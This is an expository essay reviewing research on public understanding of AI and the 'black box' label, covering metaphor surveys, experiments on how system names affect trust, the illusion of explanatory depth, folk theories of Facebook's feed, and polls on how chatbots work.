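Scientific papers are easier to count than newspaper articles because large databases index them by year. A suitable method comes from *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of words that have become associated with chatbots, such as "delve". The researchers joined the forms of each word with OR, so one search found "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving". They searched titles, abstracts and keywords in three databases, and used three more that also hold some full texts. They ran every search on the same day because the databases grow daily. They divided each year's hits by the number of publications in the database for that year. They went back to 2015 to avoid mistaking an older trend for an effect of ChatGPT.

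Nobody seems to have published a count of this kind for "black box". The trend it showed would depend on the denominator. Suppose that in one year 100 of 1,000 AI papers use the phrase, out of 100,000 papers in all fields, and that some years later 300 of 5,000 AI papers use it, out of 120,000. Those papers have risen from 0.1% to 0.25% of all papers but fallen from 10% to 6% of AI papers. The share of all papers mostly measures the growth of AI research, and only the share of AI papers shows whether AI researchers have become more likely to use the label.

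False hits are a worse problem in research papers than in newspapers. Computer scientists write about black-box testing, black-box optimisation and black-box attacks, all of which use the phrase in its technical sense. Medical papers discuss "black box warnings", the most serious safety notices that US regulators put on prescription drugs. Counting only papers that also mention neural networks would remove most of the drug warnings but keep the papers on attacks and optimisation. Someone would have to read a sample of the remaining hits to estimate what proportion are complaints about opacity.

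### Asking people for a metaphor

Texts in an archive come from people who write for a living. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, went to members of the US public instead. They recruited 12,933 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, between May 2023 and August 2024. They aimed for about a thousand a month and report twelve months of data, with gaps caused by technical problems. (July 2023 is supposed to be one of the gaps, though the appendix lists 846 participants for July.)

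Each person answered "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" by completing a sentence that began "AI is like". The instructions said there were no wrong answers and that "this is not about accuracy as much as understanding how you are thinking".

In case some participants had asked a chatbot, the researchers disabled pasting and included questions to check that participants were paying attention. They also collected 100 answers from ChatGPT and threw out the 276 participants' answers that resembled one of these too closely. After all exclusions, they had 11,790 valid metaphors.

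To sort the answers, the researchers used a language model that turns text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compressed each list to 20 numbers and ran a program that looks for dense groups. It found 50, which covered about 80% of the answers. The researchers then read through the groups and merged those that seemed to express the same idea, which left 20 metaphors. For example, a group about stringing ideas together and another about a chef combining ingredients became "synthesizer".

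That still left a fifth of the answers without a group. For each of these, the researchers measured how close its embedding was to the average embedding of every metaphor, using a number called cosine similarity. It is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. With lists of only two numbers, the similarity of (3, 4) and (5, 0) is

(3×5 + 4×0) / (5 × 5) = 15/25 = 0.6

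where each 5 in the denominator is the length of one of the lists. An answer joined its closest metaphor if the similarity was above 0.6, so this one would just miss. In the end 10,629 answers had a metaphor and 1,161 had none.

| Metaphor | Answers | Share | What one participant wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 1,233 | 10% | "A calculator" |
| Brain | 1,187 | 10% | "AI is like an electronic brain" |
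| Search engine | 1,029 | 9% | "AI works similarly to Google" |
| Genie | 498 | 4% | "It does what it is told no matter the consequences" |
| Unexplored realm | 200 | 2% | "there is so much uncertainty and so much to discover" |
| Thief | 57 | 0.5% | "Job stealing" |

"Black box" is not one of the 20 groups that Cheng and colleagues kept, evidently because their participants did not use the phrase often enough. The researchers themselves write that the inner workings of these systems are often black boxes.

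This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the smallest metaphor category, "thief", has 57 answers. A few dozen people could have written "a black box" without producing a category of their own. Their answers might be among the 1,161 leftover answers, or they might have been grouped under "computer" or "unexplored realm", which includes the answer "like a black hole". The data are public, so anyone could check by searching the original answers for the phrase.

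Of the 20, the closest to the label are probably "genie", which covers mysterious beings such as wizards and fortune tellers, and "unexplored realm". Together they account for 698 answers, or 6%, and neither changed significantly over the period. Cheng and colleagues found that people who compared AI to a genie mostly had its powers in mind, and that those who chose an ocean or outer space tended to write about discovery and wonder, so even these answers weren't mainly complaints about being unable to understand AI. Women and non-binary people used "genie" more often than men did, and non-white participants used it more often than white ones.

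### How much depends on the researchers' choices

The researchers asked how AI works in the form "AI is like ___", which gives someone who thinks that nobody knows no obvious way to say so. A person who writes "a calculator" might also believe either that engineers understand AI perfectly or that they don't understand it at all. If the researchers had asked who understands AI, the same people would have given different answers, and fewer would probably have written "a calculator".

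Many participants ignored the question and gave an opinion. Answers such as "It grinds my gears" and "Taking people's jobs" express how people feel about AI or what they expect from it. Others tried to describe the mechanism instead of giving a metaphor. One wrote that it is a computer predicting the next word, which is a fair short description of how a language model produces text. Answers are not scored for accuracy, though, because the method measures which comparison people choose. Researchers would need other questions to learn what people believe about the mechanism.

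The results also depend on the thresholds. The team chose 0.6 after looking at how well the answers matched at different values, which is sensible but still a judgement. That choice determined the category of roughly a tenth of all answers. A stricter value would have left more of them unsorted, while a looser one would have assigned more of them to the closest metaphor. The filter for chatbot answers used a similarity of 0.85, also set by eye, and removed more answers than six of the 20 metaphors contain. If ChatGPT often uses a particular comparison, people who thought of the same one unaided are more likely to have had their answers removed.

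Cheng and colleagues describe their sample as nationally representative, which they checked with a weighting procedure. But about two-thirds of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, a far higher share than among US adults in general, and very few were old. In September 2023, 0.5% of the 878 participants, or about four people, were 65 or over, compared with roughly a fifth of US adults. The percentages for each metaphor match the raw counts, so they describe the people who answered, and applying them to all Americans is risky.

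### Scoring how human a metaphor sounds

Cheng and colleagues were more interested in whether people described AI as if it were human than in whether they found it mysterious. They measured this with a language model trained to fill in missing words. Take the sentence "AI is a teacher". The program hides "AI" and asks the model how likely it is that the missing word is "he", "she" or "it". The score is

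A = log( (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) )

If the model gave "he" a probability of 0.3, "she" 0.2 and "it" 0.02 (invented figures), the ratio would be 25 and its natural logarithm about 3.2. A score above zero means a human pronoun fits better, and the researchers counted any metaphor with such a score as human-like. "AI is a library" would presumably score below zero.

By this measure, human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the twelve months. This increase appears to be relative, such as a rise from 20% of answers to about 27%. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became less common. The team also scored how warm and competent each metaphor sounded by comparing its embedding with those of words people associate with these qualities. Warmth scores rose by 41% and competence scores fell by 8%.

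The pronoun test can score similar ideas differently. One participant compared AI to a librarian who can recite every book on the shelves, and another compared it to an encyclopedia of everything. They seem to have had much the same idea, and the researchers sorted both answers under "library". The pronoun score would probably separate them, because librarians are people. Part of the rise could therefore come from a change in the nouns people prefer, with no change in what they think AI is. The trend also can't show that any individual changed their mind, because each month's responses come from different people.

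People's metaphors were correlated with their attitudes. Age, gender, ethnicity, date and how often people used AI tools explained 12% of the variation in how much they trusted AI. Adding the metaphors and the three scores raised this to 21%, and people who called AI a thief trusted it less. However, the survey asked about trust after the metaphor, and a person who has just written "thief" may answer the next question more harshly. A survey like Cheng's can't separate this effect from the influence of people's attitudes on the metaphors they choose. In *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) examine how the words people encounter affect what they think.

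### Lists of metaphors, and what has changed since 2024

A third kind of work collects metaphors without counting how often people use them. *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 survey for LawAI, lists 55 analogies from AI policy debates and sorts them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what it leads to. "Black box" comes under what AI is, alongside "brain", "alien" and "trick". Maas notes what each analogy brings to policymakers' attention, which for "black box" is opacity, the limits of explanation, the risk of losing control and a lack of accountability. He adds that the phrase can distract from the decisions and value judgements people made in building the system, and can make the technology look like a single thing that nobody can change.

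His list shows that people who discuss policy use the label. It doesn't show how common the label is, since "black box" and "slave" get one row each. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (Mishra and Henriksen, 2026) doesn't show this either. It arranges metaphors for generative AI on a scale from pure tool to mythical being, and places "black box" on the second-lowest step, next to "library", "database" and "map". A reader who thinks of a black box as mysterious might have expected it near the top, with the genies and oracles. Such rankings depend heavily on which feature of a metaphor the sorter has in mind.

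*Metaphors for AI*, an overview on the academic blog Making Science Public, describes a 2022 paper that Murray-Rust, Nicenboim and Lockton wrote for designers who work with AI. The three argue that "black box", like "training" and "bias", has become so familiar that designers no longer notice it is a metaphor, and that it can mislead them. They suggest thinking of a model as a collection of examples instead, so that designers can start by looking at the data.

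There is little evidence from after 2024. Cheng and colleagues' study appeared in the journal *Communications Psychology* in January 2026, according to the same overview, but its latest answers are from August 2024. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* compares a list of metaphors from 2024 with one from 2025. On the earlier list, "black box" is a vague warning, along with "double-edged sword" and "Pandora's box". According to the blog, critics have since moved to metaphors that name a particular harm, such as "theft-tech" for technology built on other people's work.

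That may well be true of the critics. But the 2024 list came from public discussion and the 2025 list from academic papers, and academics who study AI's harms would probably make more specific complaints than the public. The blog's author also used the chatbot Claude to help draw up both lists, and says the boundaries between them are fuzzy. To find out whether ordinary people have become more or less likely to call AI a black box, someone would have to ask a new sample Cheng's question in the same words, search the raw answers for the phrase, and ask separately whether anybody understands how AI works.

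## Testing what the label does to trust and judgement

Cheng's survey left open whether people's metaphors affect their trust in AI or the other way round. An experiment can test whether metaphors affect trust by randomly assigning people to read descriptions of a system that differ only in the name or metaphor used. People who dislike computers are then about as likely to be in one group as in another. If the groups' average trust differs by more than chance would produce, the wording caused the difference.

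### Ten names for one system

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two experiments of this kind on Prolific, with participants mostly from the UK. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model", and rated statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They had no other information, so they were rating what the term brought to mind.

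The ten terms did not include "black box", but three of the statements covered similar ideas, namely whether the thing is complex, whether its workings are easy to understand and whether even laypeople can understand it. On the complexity scale built from these statements, "machine learning" averaged 3.79 and "artificial intelligence" 3.76, against 3.25 for "computer" and 3.19 for "automated system". The choice of term explained 11% of the variation in these ratings, compared with 44% for ratings of how familiar the thing seemed.

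The same people also judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term used for the system made no significant difference to these judgements. Langer and colleagues suspect that comparing the system with a human reduced the differences between terms, because people then took every term to mean something that isn't human.

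The second experiment used two situations from a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee. In one, a system assigns a factory worker called Chris to check a machine part, based on records of which parts have worn out. In the other, it evaluates Chris's work at a customer service centre from the content and tone of his calls. Each of the 622 participants read one situation, in which the decision-maker was called either "a manager" or one of six terms for the system. They then rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7.

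| Decision-maker | Trust when assigning work | Trust when evaluating work |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.38 | 4.61 |
| Computer program | 5.28 | 2.66 |
| Robot | 5.14 | 3.04 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.94 | 2.48 |
| Automated system | 4.86 | 2.77 |
| Algorithm | 4.73 | 3.06 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.60 | 3.67 |

Calling the system a "sophisticated statistical model" instead of "artificial intelligence" raised trust by 1.19 points when the system evaluated Chris. The effect size was roughly 0.97, which is the difference divided by the typical spread of answers within the two groups (about 1.22). Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. When the system assigned work, the same term produced the lowest trust. The task affected trust more than any of the names did, since trust in "artificial intelligence" was 2.46 points higher for assigning work than for evaluating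 it.

Langer and colleagues write that people also trusted systems called "algorithm" or "robot" more than those called "artificial intelligence" overall. But the regression figures behind this claim compare the terms only within the evaluation task, and "algorithm" scored slightly below "artificial intelligence" for assigning work. Using this table to choose a name that people will reliably trust therefore requires knowing what the system is for.

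Whether a study replicated an earlier result could depend on the word used for the system. Lee had found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an algorithm that assigned work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot". With the other four terms, including Lee's "algorithm", people trusted the manager significantly more. The researchers expect such effects to shrink when people learn more about a system, for instance that its predictions were right 95% of the time in testing.

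### A travel agent modelled on a toddler

Chris's evaluator was hypothetical. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) had people use a travel chatbot after reading a description of it. Four groups were told that the chatbot was modelled after a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant, and a fifth group got no metaphor. Separate raters had judged the toddler warm but not competent, the executive competent but cold, the professional both warm and competent, and the teenager neither.

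Participants then planned a trip from Montreal by text chat. The "chatbot" was really one of five customer-support workers, who didn't know which metaphor each participant had read. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected they were chatting with a human, leaving 140 participants.

People who had read a low-competence metaphor were more willing to keep using the service than those who had read a high-competence one (an average of 4.25 out of 5, against 3.42). They were also more willing to cooperate with the chatbot (4.39 against 3.69). The metaphor's competence explained 12% of the variation in willingness to keep using the service and 19% of the variation in willingness to cooperate. Warmer metaphors also made people more willing to cooperate, but the effect was smaller.

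Khadpe and colleagues explain the competence result with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience against what they expected. A system described as a "toddler" therefore seems impressive when it can find a hotel with a spa. A second study, with 120 people in groups of about 20, added metaphors of intermediate competence, such as "middle schooler" and "recent graduate", but only "toddler" clearly stood out. This only weakly supports the paper's claim that people become steadily less willing to adopt a system as its metaphor sounds more competent.

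The effect reversed among people who had only read about the chatbot. In a third study, with 80 new participants, interest in trying the service averaged 2.95 for the high-competence metaphors and 1.5 for the low-competence ones. (The paper also reports that warmth and competence reinforced each other here, but its numbers don't fit together. It gives an F statistic of 1.54 with a p-value of 0.021, and an F that small would normally mean a p-value of about 0.2.)

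So a description can put people off a system and still make them like it more once they use it. It is hard to say whether "black box" would raise or lower expectations, because a listener might take it as a warning about the system or as a hint that it is powerful.

### Why judges seem easier to understand than algorithms

A judge's brain is at least as hard to interpret as a network's weights, and a defendant can't inspect either. People may worry more about the network partly because they overestimate how well they understand the judge.

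People tend to think they understand a mechanism better than they do until someone asks them to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used to demonstrate this in 2002. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote causal explanations of four of them. They then tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower than before they wrote the explanations.

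People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Everyday English makes this confusion easy, since someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works probably wants to pair a phone with it, not learn about radio waves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may count information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge.

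Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, applied the procedure to human and algorithmic decision-makers. In three experiments with about 400 people each, some participants considered how a judge assesses the risk of reoffending, how a recruiter evaluates video interviews or how a radiologist diagnoses disease from scans. Others considered an algorithm doing the same job. Half of each group rated their understanding from 1 to 7 straight away, and the other half explained the process first.

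| Decision-maker | Understanding, rated straight away | Understanding, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm in the judge's place | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm in the recruiter's place | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm in the radiologist's place | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain lowered the average rating by 2.13 points for the judge and by 0.93 for the algorithm in the judge's place, which closed most of the gap between them. A gap of 0.8 remained for the recruiter, perhaps because many people know something about job interviews.

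The ratings don't show that people and algorithms are equally opaque. Bonezzi and colleagues measured how well participants felt they understood, and a lower rating isn't necessarily more accurate. Ratings for algorithms also started lower, so they had less room to fall.

Bonezzi and colleagues attribute this to projection, in which people imagine how they would make a decision and assume that another person makes it in much the same way. They argue that people do this less with an algorithm. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that ordinary people are bad at it. Participants rated their understanding of how a judge or an algorithm makes this prediction before and after trying to explain it. Explaining lowered the rating for the judge by 1.38 points among participants told that people are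 good at the task, but by only 0.48 among those told that people are bad at it. For the algorithm, the corresponding drops were 0.72 and 0.91, too close to count as different.

In another experiment, some people first wrote about what made them different from a radiologist. After explaining, they lowered their ratings for the radiologist by 0.36, compared with 1.06 among people who hadn't done the writing. The same exercise made no significant difference for an algorithm. Both results fit projection, and the algorithms' lower starting point alone doesn't easily explain either.

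People seem more willing to use a system when they feel they understand it. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people. Participants believed they understood medical decisions made by humans better than those made by algorithms, and this belief made them more reluctant to use an algorithm. Brief interventions that increased people's sense of understanding the algorithm also increased their willingness to use it. Such interventions also worked outside the laboratory, in a field study of 14,013 people run through Google advertisements for a skin-cancer detection app.

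Cadario and colleagues use "black box" to describe the perception that algorithms are hard to understand. Their experiments are therefore closer to testing the label than a comparison of "algorithm" with "robot", but they changed how hard algorithms felt to understand and did not test whether hearing the phrase produces that feeling. Later experiments with explanation interfaces show that a stronger sense of understanding can be another illusion.

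### Whether critics hold machines to a double standard

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to operating a vehicle without its owner's consent and received a six-year sentence, based partly on a proprietary algorithm that rated him as highly likely to reoffend. Loomis appealed, as Bonezzi and colleagues recount, because he couldn't find out how the algorithm had reached that rating, though he couldn't have observed the judge's reasoning directly either.

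In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) agree that transparency matters, but worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Bonezzi's results support this explanation for the public, though regulators and philosophers may have better reasons for holding human and automated decisions to different standards.

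In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the double standard argument to two premises and rejects it. The first premise is that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones. The second is that, if they are, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

The second premise is weaker. If a bank's loan officers never gave proper reasons, that is a fault in the loan officers and doesn't excuse the program that replaces them. The comparison between human and algorithm matters more when somebody has to choose between them. A patient who rejects an accurate algorithm because it is opaque, then goes to a less accurate doctor whose judgement is just as opaque, gets no more transparency. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that algorithms should be held to a higher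 standard of transparency than humans in two kinds of situation.

A common reply to Zerilli and colleagues is that people can question a human decision-maker and hold that person responsible. Langer and colleagues have some indirect evidence that this matters to the public. Their participants also rated procedural justice, including whether Chris had been able to express his views and to appeal, on a five-point scale. For evaluating work, the manager averaged 2.70, which is below the middle of the scale, and the six systems averaged between 2.22 and 2.36. The text described no appeal procedure for anyone, so participants presumably relied on their own assumptions.

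Bonezzi and colleagues point out that people's accounts of their own reasoning can leave out biases they are unaware of. A judge's sincere answer may therefore be wrong, but asking for it is still useful. Once the judge has given a reason, an appeal court can reject it and a lawyer can ask why it didn't apply in the last case. An algorithm can't be held to account in this way, although the bank or court that uses it can.

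Machines have the advantage that an examiner can run the same case through a program a thousand times, changing one fact each time, which nobody can do with a judge who remembers the first hearing. The strength of the reply therefore depends on who can test the system and who answers for its decisions. People affected by an algorithm are worse off than with an opaque judge if nobody takes responsibility for its decisions and nobody outside the company may test it, but much of the difference disappears if an examiner has access and an institution takes responsibility.

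### When people want an explanation

Asking another person to explain their behaviour can be intrusive and awkward. Joseph Walther, who studies how people react when others defy their expectations, thinks people are less shy about asking a machine. *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, which he wrote with Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), examines when an explanation helps.

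Penn State's press release *To explain or not?* describes a study in which researchers built a fictitious dating site and recruited 227 single people in the United States to use it. Participants answered questions about themselves and the traits they wanted in a partner. The site told them that it normally produced five "Top Picks", then showed them two, five or ten. It also gave them a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a brief one or none, making nine combinations in all.

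According to the paper's abstract, detailed explanations increased trust and perceived understanding when the site produced more or fewer picks than expected, while brief explanations worked better when it produced the expected five. But according to the press release, people who got five picks trusted the site without an explanation, and a simple one was enough for those who got ten. In both accounts, people who got only two picks needed the detailed version. With about 25 people in each combination, the study is too small to put much weight on the finer pattern.

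Still, surprise plausibly makes people care how a system works. Yuan Sun, the lead author, said the team had expected people with ten picks to accept their good luck without question, but those people were curious too. A bank customer who expected a loan and was refused has more reason to ask about the model than one who was approved. The experiment measured only whether people felt they understood the dating site, so it doesn't show whether the detailed explanation taught them anything.

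### An experiment on the words themselves

None of these researchers compared people who were told that a system was a "black box" with people who weren't given the phrase. Any claim about how the label affects trust is therefore an inference from studies of related terms and of the feeling of not understanding.

A simple experiment could test the label's effect directly. All participants would read that a system evaluates Chris's calls. One group would also read that the system is a black box, a second that the company keeps its workings secret, and a third that even its developers don't understand how it reaches its decisions. A fourth group would read nothing more. The second and third versions separate two meanings of "black box", since a loss of trust could come from one and not the other.

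The groups would have to be larger than Langer's. Trust ratings for the evaluation task had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a point between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.3² / 0.5² ≈ 106 people

or 424 for all four. Groups of 45, about the size Langer and colleagues had, would reliably detect only differences of more than three-quarters of a point.

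The researchers should also ask about trust both before and after people use the system. Khadpe's toddler example suggests that a label that puts people off at first might later make an ordinary performance look good.

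## Finding out what non-experts believe about how these systems work

Trust ratings measure how people feel about a system but not what they think it does, and some people don't know the system exists. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, and found that 25 did not know that an algorithm decided which of their friends' posts they saw and believed they were seeing every post.

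The researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted a public story, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. They didn't ask directly about the algorithm because the question would have revealed that it existed. People who didn't know about the algorithm said the story would appear. When they missed a post, they thought it was because they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

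Everyone then saw a program called FeedVis, which listed all their friends' recent posts next to the ones Facebook had put in their feed. Seven people had assumed that friends who never appeared in their feed weren't posting. One woman said of a friend whose posts had never appeared, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person".

Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points around the 62.5% who didn't know about the algorithm. These 40 were volunteers from one area, though the researchers chose them to resemble the US population. The differences within the group are more informative. Those who knew about the algorithm opened Facebook 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the others. All seven people who managed a page or group knew, apparently because Facebook tells managers how many people each post reaches. Years of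 membership and number of friends made no clear difference. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people have to use a feed actively to discover the algorithm for themselves. Knowing about the algorithm may also make people more active, since some participants adjusted their feeds because they already knew about it.

### Theories built from experience

People who know an algorithm exists usually can't look inside it, so they work out explanations from what they see. Researchers call these explanations folk theories. One participant deliberately ignored certain friends, believing this would remove their posts. Another thought that unfollowing one person always made room for someone new. A few commented on their own posts to spread them further. *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, which also draws on interviews with 40 Facebook users, identifies ten folk theories.

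People act on these theories whether or not they are true. Eslami and colleagues mention teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed Facebook favoured commercial keywords. At the time, Facebook used close to 100,000 factors to choose stories, so no short rule could describe the whole algorithm. But someone who believes that ignoring a friend makes the friend's posts disappear may still predict her own feed quite well.

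Interviews can bring out theories that no researcher would have thought to list. They also suit Bucher's (2016) question about the situations in which people become aware of algorithms. But people may invent a theory on the spot because an interviewer wants one, and 40 interviews can't show how common a theory is. Researchers have two other main methods, each with a different limitation.

| Method | Example for a chatbot | What it can show | What it misses |
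|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | "How do you think it comes up with its answers?" | The explanation in the person's own words | How common that explanation is |
| Multiple-choice question | "Which of these is it doing when it answers?" | How many people choose each answer | Beliefs that aren't on the list |
| Prediction task | "It got this question right. Will it get that one right?" | Whether expectations match what the system does | Why people have those expectations |

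### What people choose when a poll asks how chatbots work

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults about AI. Their analysis focused on attitudes, but they published the data, and Mishra (2026) worked out the results of the knowledge questions in *How do people think AI works?*. About 86% of respondents knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but far fewer knew how chatbots do this.

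| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (correct) | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What is it doing when it answers? | Guessing the next words from learned patterns (correct) | 28% |
| | Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
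| | A human in the background writes the answer | 6% |

The four shares for the second question add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't say they didn't know. Some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses. If people who guessed chose evenly among the four options, no more than 24% of the sample guessed, because only 6% chose the human writer. Guessing would then account for at most 6 points of the 28% who answered correctly, so between 22% and 28% of respondents would have had some reason for choosing the right answer.

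A respondent who had seen a chatbot list its sources might reasonably choose "looking up", the most popular answer. Many chatbots now search the web, using a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Gizmodo's *AI Search Engines Invent Sources for 60% of Queries, Study Finds* explains that the chatbot fetches current information while it produces an answer.

But the chatbot still composes the answer itself and can get it wrong. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* reports that such tools answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and signalled a lack of confidence in only 15 of its 200 responses.

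Regular users were no better than anyone else at identifying how a chatbot produces its answers. Only 27% chose next-word guessing, while 44% chose copying from a database. Heavy Facebook users had clues about how the site worked, such as seeing far more posts from some friends than from others. Chatbot users have fewer clues, because a sentence copied from a database looks the same on the screen as one composed word by word.

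The poll also asked what it means for AI to hallucinate, and 51% knew that it means making things up. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know that AI can do this. The question tests vocabulary, though, and someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a book may never have heard the word. Mishra also finds it surprising that non-users did slightly better than users (52% against 49%), but that gap is within the poll's margin of error.

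Like Cheng's request for a metaphor, the poll's questions didn't let people answer that nobody fully knows how chatbots work. The poll therefore shows that many people misunderstand chatbots, but not whether they think anyone understands them.

Asking people to rate their own knowledge is a poor substitute for testing it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, did both in a US survey. People with high test scores called more strongly for heavy regulation. Frequent users, people in the tech industry and people who rated their knowledge as advanced or expert tended to hold views closer to those of low scorers.

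A single poll can't show whether the public is learning how these systems work. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey with three waves between October 2024 and August 2026. A series like that could show a trend if every wave included the same question about how chatbots answer.

### Knowledge, magic and the wish to use AI

Most people expect those who know more about AI to be keener to use it. In an online survey reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), 64% of 301 people said so. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI. The researchers' own seven studies mostly found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it.

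In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and then rated how far they would let a chatbot write four assignments, from 1 (not using it) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Ten more correct answers on the test went with a rating about half a point lower on average. Test scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in these ratings. The corresponding figure was about 10% in a study where 1,006 people chose between AI and a human for five tasks, but only 0.5% in a study of 1,000 people's general interest in AI products.

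Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to people seeing AI as magical. For example, someone who knows little about AI may think that a system that predicts how funny a joke is has a sense of humour, and find this awe-inspiring. Someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. People with lower scores were more likely to describe AI as magical. In the last study, they preferred AI more than high scorers did for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as emotions or a sense of humour. The relationship reversed for tasks that don't seem to need these qualities.

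Careless answering could explain part of this. A participant who clicks without reading will score badly on the test and end up near the middle of the preference scale. If attentive people prefer a human for emotional tasks and AI for calculations, careless answers would fall between those preferences and produce the same reversal. In the undergraduate study, 42% failed an attention check, though the result remained significant without them. A comparison of 27 countries, which used statistics on AI skills instead of a test, also found more enthusiasm where people knew less, but it can't show that the less knowledgeable people within each country were the enthusiasts.

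These results seem to conflict with those of Cadario and colleagues, who found that people were more willing to use a medical algorithm when they felt they understood it. But a feeling of understanding is different from a good score on a test, and a medical decision may not seem magical in the way a poem does.

Finding AI magical is also different from overestimating it. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that marketing AI as magic may lead consumers to overestimate what it can do. But in the study that measured this, low scorers thought AI was less capable than high scorers did, and feared it more. To find out whether anyone overestimates a system, researchers have to compare people's expectations of the system with what it does.

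### Guessing what else a model can do

Nobody can try every question on a chatbot, so people generalise from the few answers they have seen, just as they generalise about each other. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar. You might expect that friend to be good at constructing sentences too.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, used Prolific to collect 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then change the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change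 their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model called BERT to predict many of them. Its predictions suggest that a wrong answer changes people's minds more often than a right one.

The trouble is that a model's abilities may not go together as a person's do. Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, correctly worked out a quantity in an economics problem but failed at

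((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7))

which is −3. It knew that Hume based morality on sympathy, but it couldn't pick the clearly immoral act from a stabbing and a parent taking away a son's games. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer had become more confident about the question that the model then got wrong.

A more capable model can therefore be less reliable for its user. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Its user notices this, asks it 100 arithmetic questions, and gets 100 right answers. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Its user concludes that it can do all mathematics, asks 100 questions of each of the three kinds, and gets 200 right answers out of 300.

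Vafa and colleagues claim that something like this happens with real models when mistakes are costly. They score each expectation with

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where b is a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and α sets how much its wrong answers count. They then divide by the highest score possible. With α at 1, someone who is 80% sure gets 0.8 if the model is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. GPT-4 came out best of eight models on this setting, with an average of 0.569. With α at 99, which suits a user who needs to be 99% sure before relying on the model, GPT-4 came out worst with 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca got 0.392.

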